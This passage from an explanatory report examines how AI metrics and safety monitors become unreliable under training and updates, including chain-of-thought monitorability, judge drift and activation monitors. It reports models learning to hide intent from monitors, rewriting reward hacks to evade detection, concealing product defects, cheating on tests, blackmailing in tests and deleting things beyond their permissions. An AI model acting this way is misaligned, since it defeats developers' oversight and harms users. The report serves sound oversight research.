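Whether to train on $O$ depends on what the developer needs it for. If the aim is the best possible system, training on $O$ is better, because it gives a quality of 1.73 instead of 1.50. If the developer may release only systems with a quality of at least 2, training on $O$ leads to a mistake, because the system scores 2.60 and passes despite its quality of 1.73. If the developer had held $O$ back and its errors were independent, the weaker system would have scored 1.50 and correctly failed.

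A developer who knew the size of the errors could correct for them by multiplying 2.60 by two-thirds. Developers rarely know this, and the errors can grow as training leads a system to behave in ways that nobody anticipated when building the measure. A third measure with independent errors would have an expected value of 1.73 and would reveal the problem, provided that the developer kept it out of training.

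### When more training makes the system worse

In this calculation, a higher score always goes with higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues found that this stops being true for language models. They needed a "true" score that they could measure as often as they liked, so they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences between pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

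They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero at the start and grows as its replies become less like the original ones. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gold score $R$ follows one of two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The formula on the left is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ replies and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, and the formula on the right is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ how quickly it fades. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score under best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 replies. With 60,000 replies it falls to 1.16, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues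 chose the best-of-$n$ formula after testing up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence.

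The experiments also suggest why selecting among finished versions makes a measure unreliable more slowly than training on it does. Doubling the number of replies in best-of-$n$ adds at most 0.7 to the divergence, while doubling the number of reinforcement learning steps roughly quadruples the divergence. The comparison is loose because reinforcement learning needs more divergence to achieve the same effect.

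These were GPT-3 models, but newer experiments with the same design show a similar limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more training brings no further benefit and may do harm. More data raises this limit very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so the achievable improvement rises by only about 41%. A developer who puts a safety measure in the reward can use this as a rough guide to when to stop, and a measure based on a few thousand human judgements doesn't support much training.

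### Rebuilding the measure in every round

A reward model learns from the replies of an early version of the system and becomes less accurate as training changes the system's replies. One remedy is to collect new judgements on the latest replies and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, a small language model wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better reply in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model, the proxy, on those choices and used it to train the language model for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they compared the proxy's scores with the gold model's on 2,000 instructions that neither the proxy nor the language model had trained on. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

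In the first round, the gold score fell sharply and turned negative once the divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried.

Proxies that learned from all the judgements collected so far did much better than proxies that learned only from the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original version in each round also helped a lot. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's model and trained the proxy on a fixed-size sample of the judgements, the model never recovered from its early overoptimisation. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the proxy was new each time. A developer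 who finds that a chatbot has learned to exploit a safety measure may therefore have to return to an earlier version of the chatbot as well as fix the measure.

This is some of the best evidence for revising performance metrics after an update, but Wolf and colleagues needed a gold model that didn't change between rounds to see that the new proxies were better. The remedy might also be less effective in practice than in the experiment, where the gold model defines quality and so can't be wrong, as human raters can. If raters like flattery, four rounds of fresh judgements will produce a reward model that matches that preference more closely.

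### OpenAI's metric for monitorability

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, can be especially useful for oversight because it may reveal that the model is about to cheat or has guessed that it is being tested. Training can easily make this reasoning unreliable, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. OpenAI concluded in March 2025 that penalising a model's visible reasoning may help in the short run, but that some misbehaviour remains and the model may learn to hide its intent (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Most Forbidden Technique*).

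To find out whether training has done such damage, a developer needs to measure monitorability, or how well a reader of the model's reasoning and actions can tell what it is doing. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe the metric that OpenAI uses. A second model, the monitor, reads what the first one wrote and predicts whether it did some particular thing, such as cheat on a coding test. The score is

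$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

If the monitor catches 80% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work, the score is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

OpenAI chose this formula over more common ones because it doesn't depend on how often a model cheats. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of cheating and 99% of honest work scores 0.98 whether the model cheats in half of all tasks or in one in a thousand. At the lower rate, about nine in ten of the monitor's alarms are false. The metric is therefore good for comparing one version of a model with the next, but it doesn't measure how much work the alarms will create for staff.

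Someone has to know what the model really did before they can score the monitor. OpenAI's 13 evaluations establish this in three ways:

- Some set an impossible task. If a program passes tests that no honest program could pass, the model must have cheated.
- Some use mathematics or physics problems with only a few routes to the answer. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor should be able to find one of those routes in its reasoning.
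- Some change one thing in the prompt and look for a change in behaviour. Suppose a model picks a particular answer 25% of the time, and 85% of the time when the prompt hints at it. The hint must then explain at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the cases. The monitor gets full marks for detection if it reports the hint's influence in at least that share of them.

With the last method, the metric can fail when a model improves. During the training of OpenAI's o3 model, one monitorability score fell because the model had almost stopped doing what the test was meant to provoke, which left mostly noise to measure. Guan and colleagues concluded that they probably needed to revise the threshold for excluding such cases, so a fixed monitorability metric can need updating too.

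Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final result. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitorability rose early in two large training runs of this kind and didn't fall much overall. However, Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a decline in newer models.

Guan and colleagues also damaged monitorability on purpose to see whether their evaluations would detect the damage. A model's monitorability score dropped sharply when they rewarded it for making its reasoning uninformative in general. When they penalised it for mentioning three specific topics, its score fell on only one of the 13 evaluations, and only slightly. They suspect the effect was small because those topics seldom came up in training.

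The small effect is reassuring about accidents, but it also shows how an average can hide a problem. If 12 evaluations stay at 0.80 and one falls to 0.40, the average drops only to 0.77. A developer who tracks the average might dismiss that drop as noise, even if the evaluation that fell is the one that measures sabotage.

### How graders came to read chains of thought

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally let their training systems grade chains of thought. OpenAI had a standing commitment not to put optimisation pressure directly on the reasoning of its most advanced models, as its researchers Korbak, Carroll and Baker describe.

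Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error let the code that calculates rewards see Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some example transcripts from earlier models had also passed through filters that could read the reasoning.

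Anthropic said it didn't know how much the error had changed the model's reasoning. In one test, it replaced the reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model solved mathematics problems just as well, so the exact wording was probably not carrying a hidden message. In another test, models had to complete a secret side task without alerting a monitor. Among transcripts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8%, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error may have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had the same error, so comparing the two can't isolate the error's effect.

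Anthropic had made this kind of mistake before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a separate error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. It also lists an exposure in Claude Opus 4, which it attributes to miscommunication. It argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the earlier error in Opus 4.6.

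Some of OpenAI's graders, the language models that score transcripts to set the reward, had access to the reasoning of the models they were grading. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, which are complete records of the model's work on a task. OpenAI found the mistake by building software to detect this kind of training and running it on past runs. It gave an early draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

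According to the review, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence that the damage was small. Graders' scores did not measurably change when they could see the reasoning. The monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training, and when OpenAI reran training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, the score was again unaffected. OpenAI had also deliberately graded reasoning in a series of experiments, and this did not change the properties it was studying. All but one of these experiments involved more graded samples than any of the released models.

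Redwood Research broadly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern they would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Most of the remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose that a model mentions a worrying goal in one in 1,000 of the affected trajectories and that the grader penalizes it only in those cases. If 1.5% of trajectories are affected, this would happen in 15 of every million. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning. Its monitorability score would then stay the same, so the developer would not notice that it had lost a warning.

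OpenAI's comparison of graders couldn't rule this out. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree in 3% of cases because their instructions are worded slightly differently. An effect of 1% would be hard to detect against that variation, but a training run may be large enough for it to matter. The reviewer guesses that the whole run used about ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If so, 1.5% of it is 150 billion tokens, and even 1% of that is 1.5 billion. Redwood Research thinks this may be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the real figure but treats it as a trade secret.

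The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% probability that the training had suppressed statements of this kind, and thought two other influences might matter more. OpenAI trains some models on the output of earlier ones, which can pass on habits of reasoning, and rewards for final answers can also affect the reasoning that precedes them. Preventing graders from seeing chains of thought would not stop either influence. OpenAI released most of its monitorability evaluations in April 2026, along with the code for the metric, so other researchers can look for such effects in models whose reasoning they can read.

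### Rewarding informative reasoning

Although training may damage monitorability, it may also be able to protect it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues propose rewarding a model when its reasoning helps to predict its answer. They measure this using the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

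During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt $x$. For an attempt with reasoning $z$ and answer $a$, the extra reward depends on

$$\hat{I} = \log \pi(a \mid z, x) - \log\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(a \mid z_k, x)\right)$$

where $\pi(a \mid z, x)$ is the probability the model gives to its answer after its own reasoning, and the sum runs over the reasoning from all 16 attempts. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the result is log 4, or about 1.39. If it is equally likely after any of them, the result is zero. Vague reasoning that would suit any answer therefore earns nothing. Nobody has to label the reasoning as good or bad, and no monitor takes part.

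Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning as well as the prompt can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the information the reasoning carries about the behaviour being monitored. If $I$ is 0.02, even a perfect monitor can gain no more than 20 percentage points. However, their reward is based on the information the reasoning carries about the whole answer, and much of that information may have nothing to do with cheating, so a higher reward makes good monitoring possible but doesn't guarantee it.

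They tested the reward in three settings where a model could cheat. In the first, models were rewarded for writing programs that passed two visible tests, while a hidden third test checked whether the programs worked. In the second, models solved difficult math problems graded by a checker that accepted some wrong answers. In the third, models translated theorems into the formal language Lean and earned reward for anything that compiled, even if it was meaningless.

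Keeping a monitor out of the reward didn't keep it reliable in the mathematics and Lean settings, where monitors became less accurate even when the reward depended only on the task. Adding a reward for reasoning that a monitor judged honest made accuracy worse in all three settings. When the reward included both the monitor and mutual information, the monitor stayed accurate in programming, where models unlearned cheating, and in mathematics, where they never developed it. In Lean, models cheated less but didn't stop, and monitor accuracy held up less well.

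The method can also repair damage from earlier training. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly, which removed some of the steps a monitor needs. They then trained it on mutual information, with a penalty for changing its answers. The monitorability score in this table differs from OpenAI's measure and combines an AI judge's ratings of how easy the reasoning is to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning is present.

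| Version | Typical length of reasoning (tokens) | Correct answers | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 886 | 45% | 0.92 |
| After training to be brief | 256 | 46% | 0.80 |
| After repair with a strong penalty | 341 | 47% | 0.86 |
| After repair with a weak penalty | 598 | 46% | 0.90 |

The repaired models were as accurate as the original but wrote more than the brief version. A developer pays for every token, so a company under pressure to cut costs might choose the brief version, which scores 0.80.

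A harder test used a customer service model that other researchers had trained to conceal product defects. The model denied known defects 75.7% of the time, and a monitor reading its reasoning correctly judged whether it was being deceptive in only 72.8% of cases. After training on mutual information, the model always disclosed the defects and the monitor was always right. Results were less consistent in an experiment on whether a model's reasoning mentions that it is in a test. The share that mentioned it started at 11.8% and ended between 7.2% and 28.1%, depending on the size of the penalty.

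Mutual information becomes a performance metric once it is in the reward, and in the experiments it then tracked monitor accuracy less closely. In the programming setting with the monitor in the reward, the correlation between the two during training was 0.84, so a fall in one was a good sign of a fall in the other. After the researchers added mutual information to the reward, the correlation dropped to 0.19. In mathematics it dropped from 0.48 to −0.12. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward kept the reasoning informative whatever happened to the monitor. Part of the reason may also be that both measures stayed high and so had little room to vary together. Either way, a developer who trains on mutual information can no longer rely on it as an early warning and needs another way to check whether the monitor still works.

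### When the damage is large, small or unknown

How unreliable a measure becomes depends heavily on how long and how directly something optimises against it. Anthropic tested this on the monitor it uses to catch reward hacking during training. It took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make detection less likely. With a single attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack still triggered a severe warning. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's explanations, about 40% of the hacks no longer triggered one. Anthropic considers the second case unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against this monitor. The result should concern a developer who does train against its monitor, since training involves far more than 50 attempts.

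Training on a measure is likely to do little damage to it when the training is brief and the behaviour is common and easy to check. For example, when a model refuses harmless requests, Anthropic adds examples of the correct behaviour to its training, and anyone can check afterwards whether the model still refuses. The damage is likely to be large when training continues well beyond the data behind the measure, or when the system can satisfy the measure by changing what it writes without changing how it behaves.

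For rare behaviour in very large training runs, nobody outside the companies can say how much damage to expect. To help estimate it, Redwood Research suggests dividing the average change in reward when a grader can see the reasoning by the usual variation in reward. If this ratio is one ten-thousandth, the reviewer estimates that a run of a billion trajectories affects the reasoning about as much as 100,000 trajectories graded only on the reasoning. This assumes that the effect grows in proportion, and the reviewer knows of no strong evidence for or against that. Developers could publish the ratio without revealing the size of their training runs, but outsiders would need both to judge the risk.

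When an oversight measure reveals a problem, a developer can respond without training on that measure. Anthropic describes keeping three sets of material apart. It uses its main oversight, which includes audits and the monitoring of real use, only to discover problems. When staff find one, they build a small test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix resembles neither the test nor the material used for oversight. After early users at Anthropic saw Mythos Preview exceed its permissions and delete things it shouldn't have, the company wrote new training tasks that penalised such behaviour without copying the situations where it had occurred. Any improvement in those situations would have to come from a more general change in the model.

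Fixing a model's behaviour without training on the test that detects it takes time, and users have a model with a known fault in the meantime. When some Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests, Anthropic spent several months on a remedy that used data very different from the test. It has deliberately left another behaviour, whistleblowing, alone because it hasn't studied the causes closely enough to fix it without the risk of making it harder to detect.

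## How to tell whether a metric still describes the system

Keeping a metric out of training helps protect it, but an update can still make it misleading. The score can change when quality hasn't, or stay the same while quality falls. The update may have changed how the model formats its answers, which requests it gets wrong, or how it represents information internally. Sometimes only the scoring software has changed. Each of these problems needs a different check.

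### Changed habits of answering

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One task was to say whether a number such as 17077 is prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 correctly classified 97.6% of 500 numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described this as a complete reversal in apparent accuracy.

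The 500 numbers in the original test were all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that calls every number composite scores 0% on primes and 100% on composites, with no change in its arithmetic skill.

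Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on each half of the revised test, calculated from their counts.

| Numbers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All | 84.0% | 51.1% |

Accuracy still fell by 33 points on a balanced test, so the choice of numbers doesn't explain the whole drop. The March version recognised 70% of the composites, which it couldn't have done by always guessing "prime". But most of these composites were easy to recognise, since about 95% of composites in this range have a factor below 30 and more than half are even. Narayanan and Kapoor had left such numbers out to rule out shortcuts like checking the last digit, which probably explains why the March version did so much worse on their composites.

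The length of the answers suggests another cause. The prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step. Its replies averaged 638 characters in March but about four in June, the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues removed that instruction, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a gap of only about nine points.

The results were even clearer on a second task, in which GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. With the instruction to reason, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% in the June version. Without it, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version was no worse at answering straight away, but it had largely stopped writing out its working when asked.

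Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, and later training affects which of them it displays. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capabilities, but they point out that this does little to help someone whose prompts have stopped working. Chen and colleagues' scores accurately described how GPT-4 responded to their prompts, but were poor evidence of its mathematical ability.

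The results on programming depend even more on what the metric is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems and sent each answer, unedited, to a website that runs code against tests. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, so it couldn't run as delivered. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code from the same answers, the share that passed instead rose from 52% to 70%. The fall matters to a company whose software runs the model's output automatically, while a programmer who copies code out of a chat window benefits from the gain.

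Formatting can also create a false improvement. In another test, GPT-4 supplied the answers for a program that searches Wikipedia, and its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. At least some of the March failures were correct answers that the program couldn't read because GPT-4 had put them in the wrong format. Developers may be less likely to catch this kind of error, since people tend to investigate bad results more thoroughly than good ones.

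These are problems of validity, the degree to which a metric measures what it is said to measure. A developer can test for them by saving every raw answer and scoring it twice, once as delivered and once with the formatting removed. It can also reword the prompts and check that a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. If these checks change a conclusion from "worse" to "better", the developer should report format and ability as separate metrics.

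### When the average stays flat

An update can fix some answers and break as many others, leaving the average where it was. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between one version and the next:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. To estimate the rate, a developer runs both versions on the same requests and counts how often their actions differ. The same method works for right and wrong answers.

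For example, a pharmacy might test two versions of its chatbot on the same 1,000 questions and get these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 710 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 |

Both versions score 80%, but 180 outcomes have changed, so the change rate is 18%. If most of the 90 new mistakes concern doses for children, the update has made the chatbot more dangerous. In general, if an update fixes a share $f$ of the answers and breaks a share $b$, the average moves by $f - b$ and the change rate is $f + b$. A developer who sees only the average can't work out either share.

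Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on 340 questions from the US medical licensing exam changed by less than one point between March and June, yet 27.9% of its answers were different. Some of these changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect the score.

An update is supposed to change things, so a high change rate isn't necessarily a failure. Abbas and colleagues use it to pick out requests for someone to inspect, which in the pharmacy's case means reading 180 answers instead of 1,000. They also warn that it misses changes in content if the developer counts only types of outcome. If both versions answer a question about paracetamol but give different doses, the outcome is "answer" both times. The developer has to score correctness as well, and should use some new requests alongside the old ones.

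Some answers will differ between runs even if nobody has updated the system. When Chen and colleagues ran the March version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 2.8% of its answers changed. For the June version, 7.0% changed. Between the two versions, about 27% changed, so chance explains only a small part of the difference.

Subtracting the average rate of self-disagreement gives a reasonable correction, here 27 − 4.9, or about 22 points. The reason is easiest to see with right and wrong answers. If the old version gets a question right with probability $p$ and the new one with probability $q$, then

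$$\underbrace{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}_{\text{between versions}} - \underbrace{\left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right]}_{\text{average self-disagreement}} = (p-q)^2$$

The corrected change rate is zero if the update didn't change the probability of a correct answer, and positive if it did. Without the correction, a question that each version answers correctly half the time would show a change rate of 50%, even though that probability hadn't changed.

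Averages vary from run to run too. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) regularly runs about 100 short everyday tasks, such as identifying birds and reading transit maps, on models from seven companies. In the second half of August 2026, two of the best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, swapped places, and no model showed a consistent trend. The researchers suggest that models may both improve and get worse after release. Chance explains the results equally well, because each run gave a model only one attempt at each task. Running all the tasks five times on the same day would show how much of the variation is noise. A trial in July may have detected a real change. It suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol had become worse within days, and OpenAI reported changes to the model on 29 July.

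Rare errors are especially hard to distinguish from noise. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests that hospitals group monitoring by capability instead of by task. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write up appointments and draft discharge instructions. Each use produces a few summaries with missing information, too few to attract attention. Reviewing them together shows that the model drops facts when the input is too long.

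An invented example shows how much pooling results across tasks can help. If 1% of summaries normally have something missing, a task with 400 summaries should produce about four faulty ones. Eight or more would occur by chance about one time in 20, which is weak evidence of a problem. If each of the three tasks produces eight, the total is 24 instead of the expected 12, and a total at least that high would occur by chance only about one time in 700. Pooling also helps when a supplier changes a model without announcing it, since every task that uses the model may be affected. But pooling can hide a problem that affects only one task, so the hospital still needs the separate figures.

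### Monitors that read a model's internal states

Some safety metrics depend on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An activation monitor is a small classifier trained to detect a pattern in these numbers, such as the one a harmful request produces. It takes little compute to run and can flag a problem before the model writes anything. But developers train it on one version of a model, and an update can change what the numbers mean.

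Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how often this happens in two open models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights. Duan trained monitors for four tasks: recognising harmful requests, recognising personal information, recognising high-stakes situations, and separating dangerous requests from harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Duan then froze the monitors, updated the models in up to 12 ways and tested the monitors again on the same examples. With monitors at six depths in each model and five training runs for each, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

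Some updates quantised the models, storing their weights less precisely so that they cost less to run. Others fine-tuned them, training them further on a narrower set of examples. Duan fine-tuned the models with adapters, small sets of extra weights that can stay separate or be merged into the model. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one (or the equivalent for whatever the monitor detects). AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

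| Update | Comparisons | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, separate adapter | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning, merged adapter | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning a quantised model | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuning pushed about one in seven monitors below an AUC of 0.70, the level under which Duan treats a monitor as unusable. The effect also depended heavily on the monitor's purpose. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for personal information, but in only 8% for telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which is likely to disturb the activations that the personal-information monitor reads. But fine-tuning on safety did little harm to the monitor for dangerous requests,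 so a developer can't predict which monitors will fail from the subject of the new training alone.

AUC can understate the practical damage. The harmful-request monitor's typical loss in AUC was only 0.024. But a company that screens millions of messages has to keep false alarms rare. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests that the typical monitor caught fell by ten percentage points. Developers should therefore test a monitor at the false-alarm rate they use in deployment.

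The updates usually preserved the information that the monitors used but moved it within the model's activations, so the old monitors became less accurate. When Duan trained new monitors on the updated models, they typically recovered about 98% of the lost accuracy. A developer can also repair the old monitor without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, calculating how to convert the new activations into the old ones, and giving the converted activations to the monitor. In a smaller set of tests, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. For personal information, AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

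A developer needs labels to check whether the repair worked, though not to make it. The developer also has to keep the old model running long enough to make the comparison. Duan tested only two small models, so the failure rates may be quite different for the largest models or those that go through long reinforcement learning. The results are still a good reason to treat every round of fine-tuning as a trigger for updating activation monitors, and to run a quicker check after quantisation.

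Another option is to build a monitor that depends less on one version. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by how its activations compare with those of several hundred fixed reference texts. The comparison uses the angle between two sets of activations $u$ and $v$:

$$s(u, v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

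An update that rotates all the activations together may break a standard monitor, but it doesn't change the angles between activations. Bakker and Louizos found that monitors based on these angles worked better after updates than standard ones, and often worked on entirely different models, though less accurately. On one set of harmful and harmless conversations, AUC was about 0.95 on the model used for training and 0.86 on others, a drop Duan would consider large. A developer could use an angle-based monitor immediately after an update, while testing or retraining the usual one.

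### When the judge changes

Companies increasingly use a second language model, called a judge, to score their system's output. A judge can read thousands of answers a day, but its supplier may update it. If the score then falls, the system may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter.

Upgrading to a newer judge doesn't always improve the metric. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested judges on four sets of answers that people had already rated. Across four successive releases of the MiniMax model, no step produced a reliable gain in accuracy. The largest judge tested from the Qwen3 family was far better than the smallest on one set (68% against 46%) and slightly worse on another (77% against 78%). A company that swaps judges may therefore see its scores change by different amounts on different kinds of work.

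They also checked whether each judge preferred an answer because of its position, by showing it two answers and then the same two in reverse order. The newest MiniMax release changed its verdict in 14.7% of cases, at least as often as any earlier release. The smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32% of its verdicts. A developer can run this check without human labels, since the order should never affect the verdict, and can reduce the problem by randomising the order.

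Asking the same judge several times is less useful, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The program that reads the verdicts can also introduce errors. In an experiment where judges debated each other, Yang and colleagues' software counted any unreadable verdict in the first round as a vote for the first answer. They hadn't saved the raw text, so they couldn't tell how much of the apparent benefit of debate came from this rule.

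A developer can separate a change in the judge from a change in the system by keeping a fixed set of human-scored answers and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The answers and the human scores never change, so if the judge's scores move away from the human scores, the judge must have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into an automatic alarm.

It is hard to tell when a gap between judge and human is large enough to matter. A common method is to run a statistical test on recent results every time a new one arrives, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test. Li found that this method raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

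Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a total of 1 and bets that the judge has become more generous. After each fixed answer, it multiplies the total by

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda(g_i - q_0)$$

where $g_i$ is the latest gap between the judge's score and the human one, $q_0$ is the average gap at the start (both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. A second series of bets, with the sign reversed, covers a judge that has become stricter. As long as the judge stays the same, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that a total *ever* reaches 40 is at most one in 40. With two series of bets, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20, no matter how often or how long the team looks.

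Suppose the judge starts to score every answer 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, which raises the rescaled gap by 0.05. If $\lambda$ is 1, the total grows by 5% with each fixed answer and passes 40 after 76 of them. A team that re-scores one fixed answer for every ten new conversations would wait 760 conversations for a warning. Re-scoring more often gives an earlier warning but costs more.

Li tested the method on two real changes. When one version of Google's Gemini silently replaced another as the judge, the alarm correctly identified the judge as the source in all 60 runs. The other change, an instruction to score more strictly, also made the product look worse and could set off the alarm for the product first. Li therefore waits for a set number of further items before attributing the problem to the product, in case the fixed answers reveal a change in the judge. With a wait of 300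 items, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs. It was right in all 240 runs on a second type of task, where the stricter instruction had a larger effect and was easier to detect. Two changes are a small sample, and a judge could also change in ways that don't show up on the fixed answers.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, explain why fixed cases aren't enough. They describe an AI scribe that writes notes on medical appointments and a judge that grades the notes. Re-scoring old notes that clinicians have labelled can reveal a change in the judge, but not whether the judge works on the notes the scribe writes today, for different patients or in a new format. Clinicians therefore also need to review a random sample of fresh notes without seeing the judge's verdict.

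Comparing the two sets of results helps to locate the problem. If the judge's scores fall on both the new notes and the fixed ones, the judge has probably become stricter. If they fall only on the new notes, and clinicians also find those notes worse, the scribe has probably deteriorated or is handling harder cases. The most worrying result is a steady judge score while clinicians find more mistakes. In Abou Mrad and colleagues' example, the scribe leaves out that a patient should seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge misses the omission because its instructions don't mention follow-up advice. Adding an instruction to check for completeness might not help much. The paper cites research in which judges with that instruction still detected missing facts at a rate close to chance.

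The judge's rate of agreement with clinicians can hide this failure. If five of 100 notes are unsafe, and the judge passes all five and wrongly flags five safe ones, it agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. A developer should therefore report what share of the unsafe notes the judge catches.

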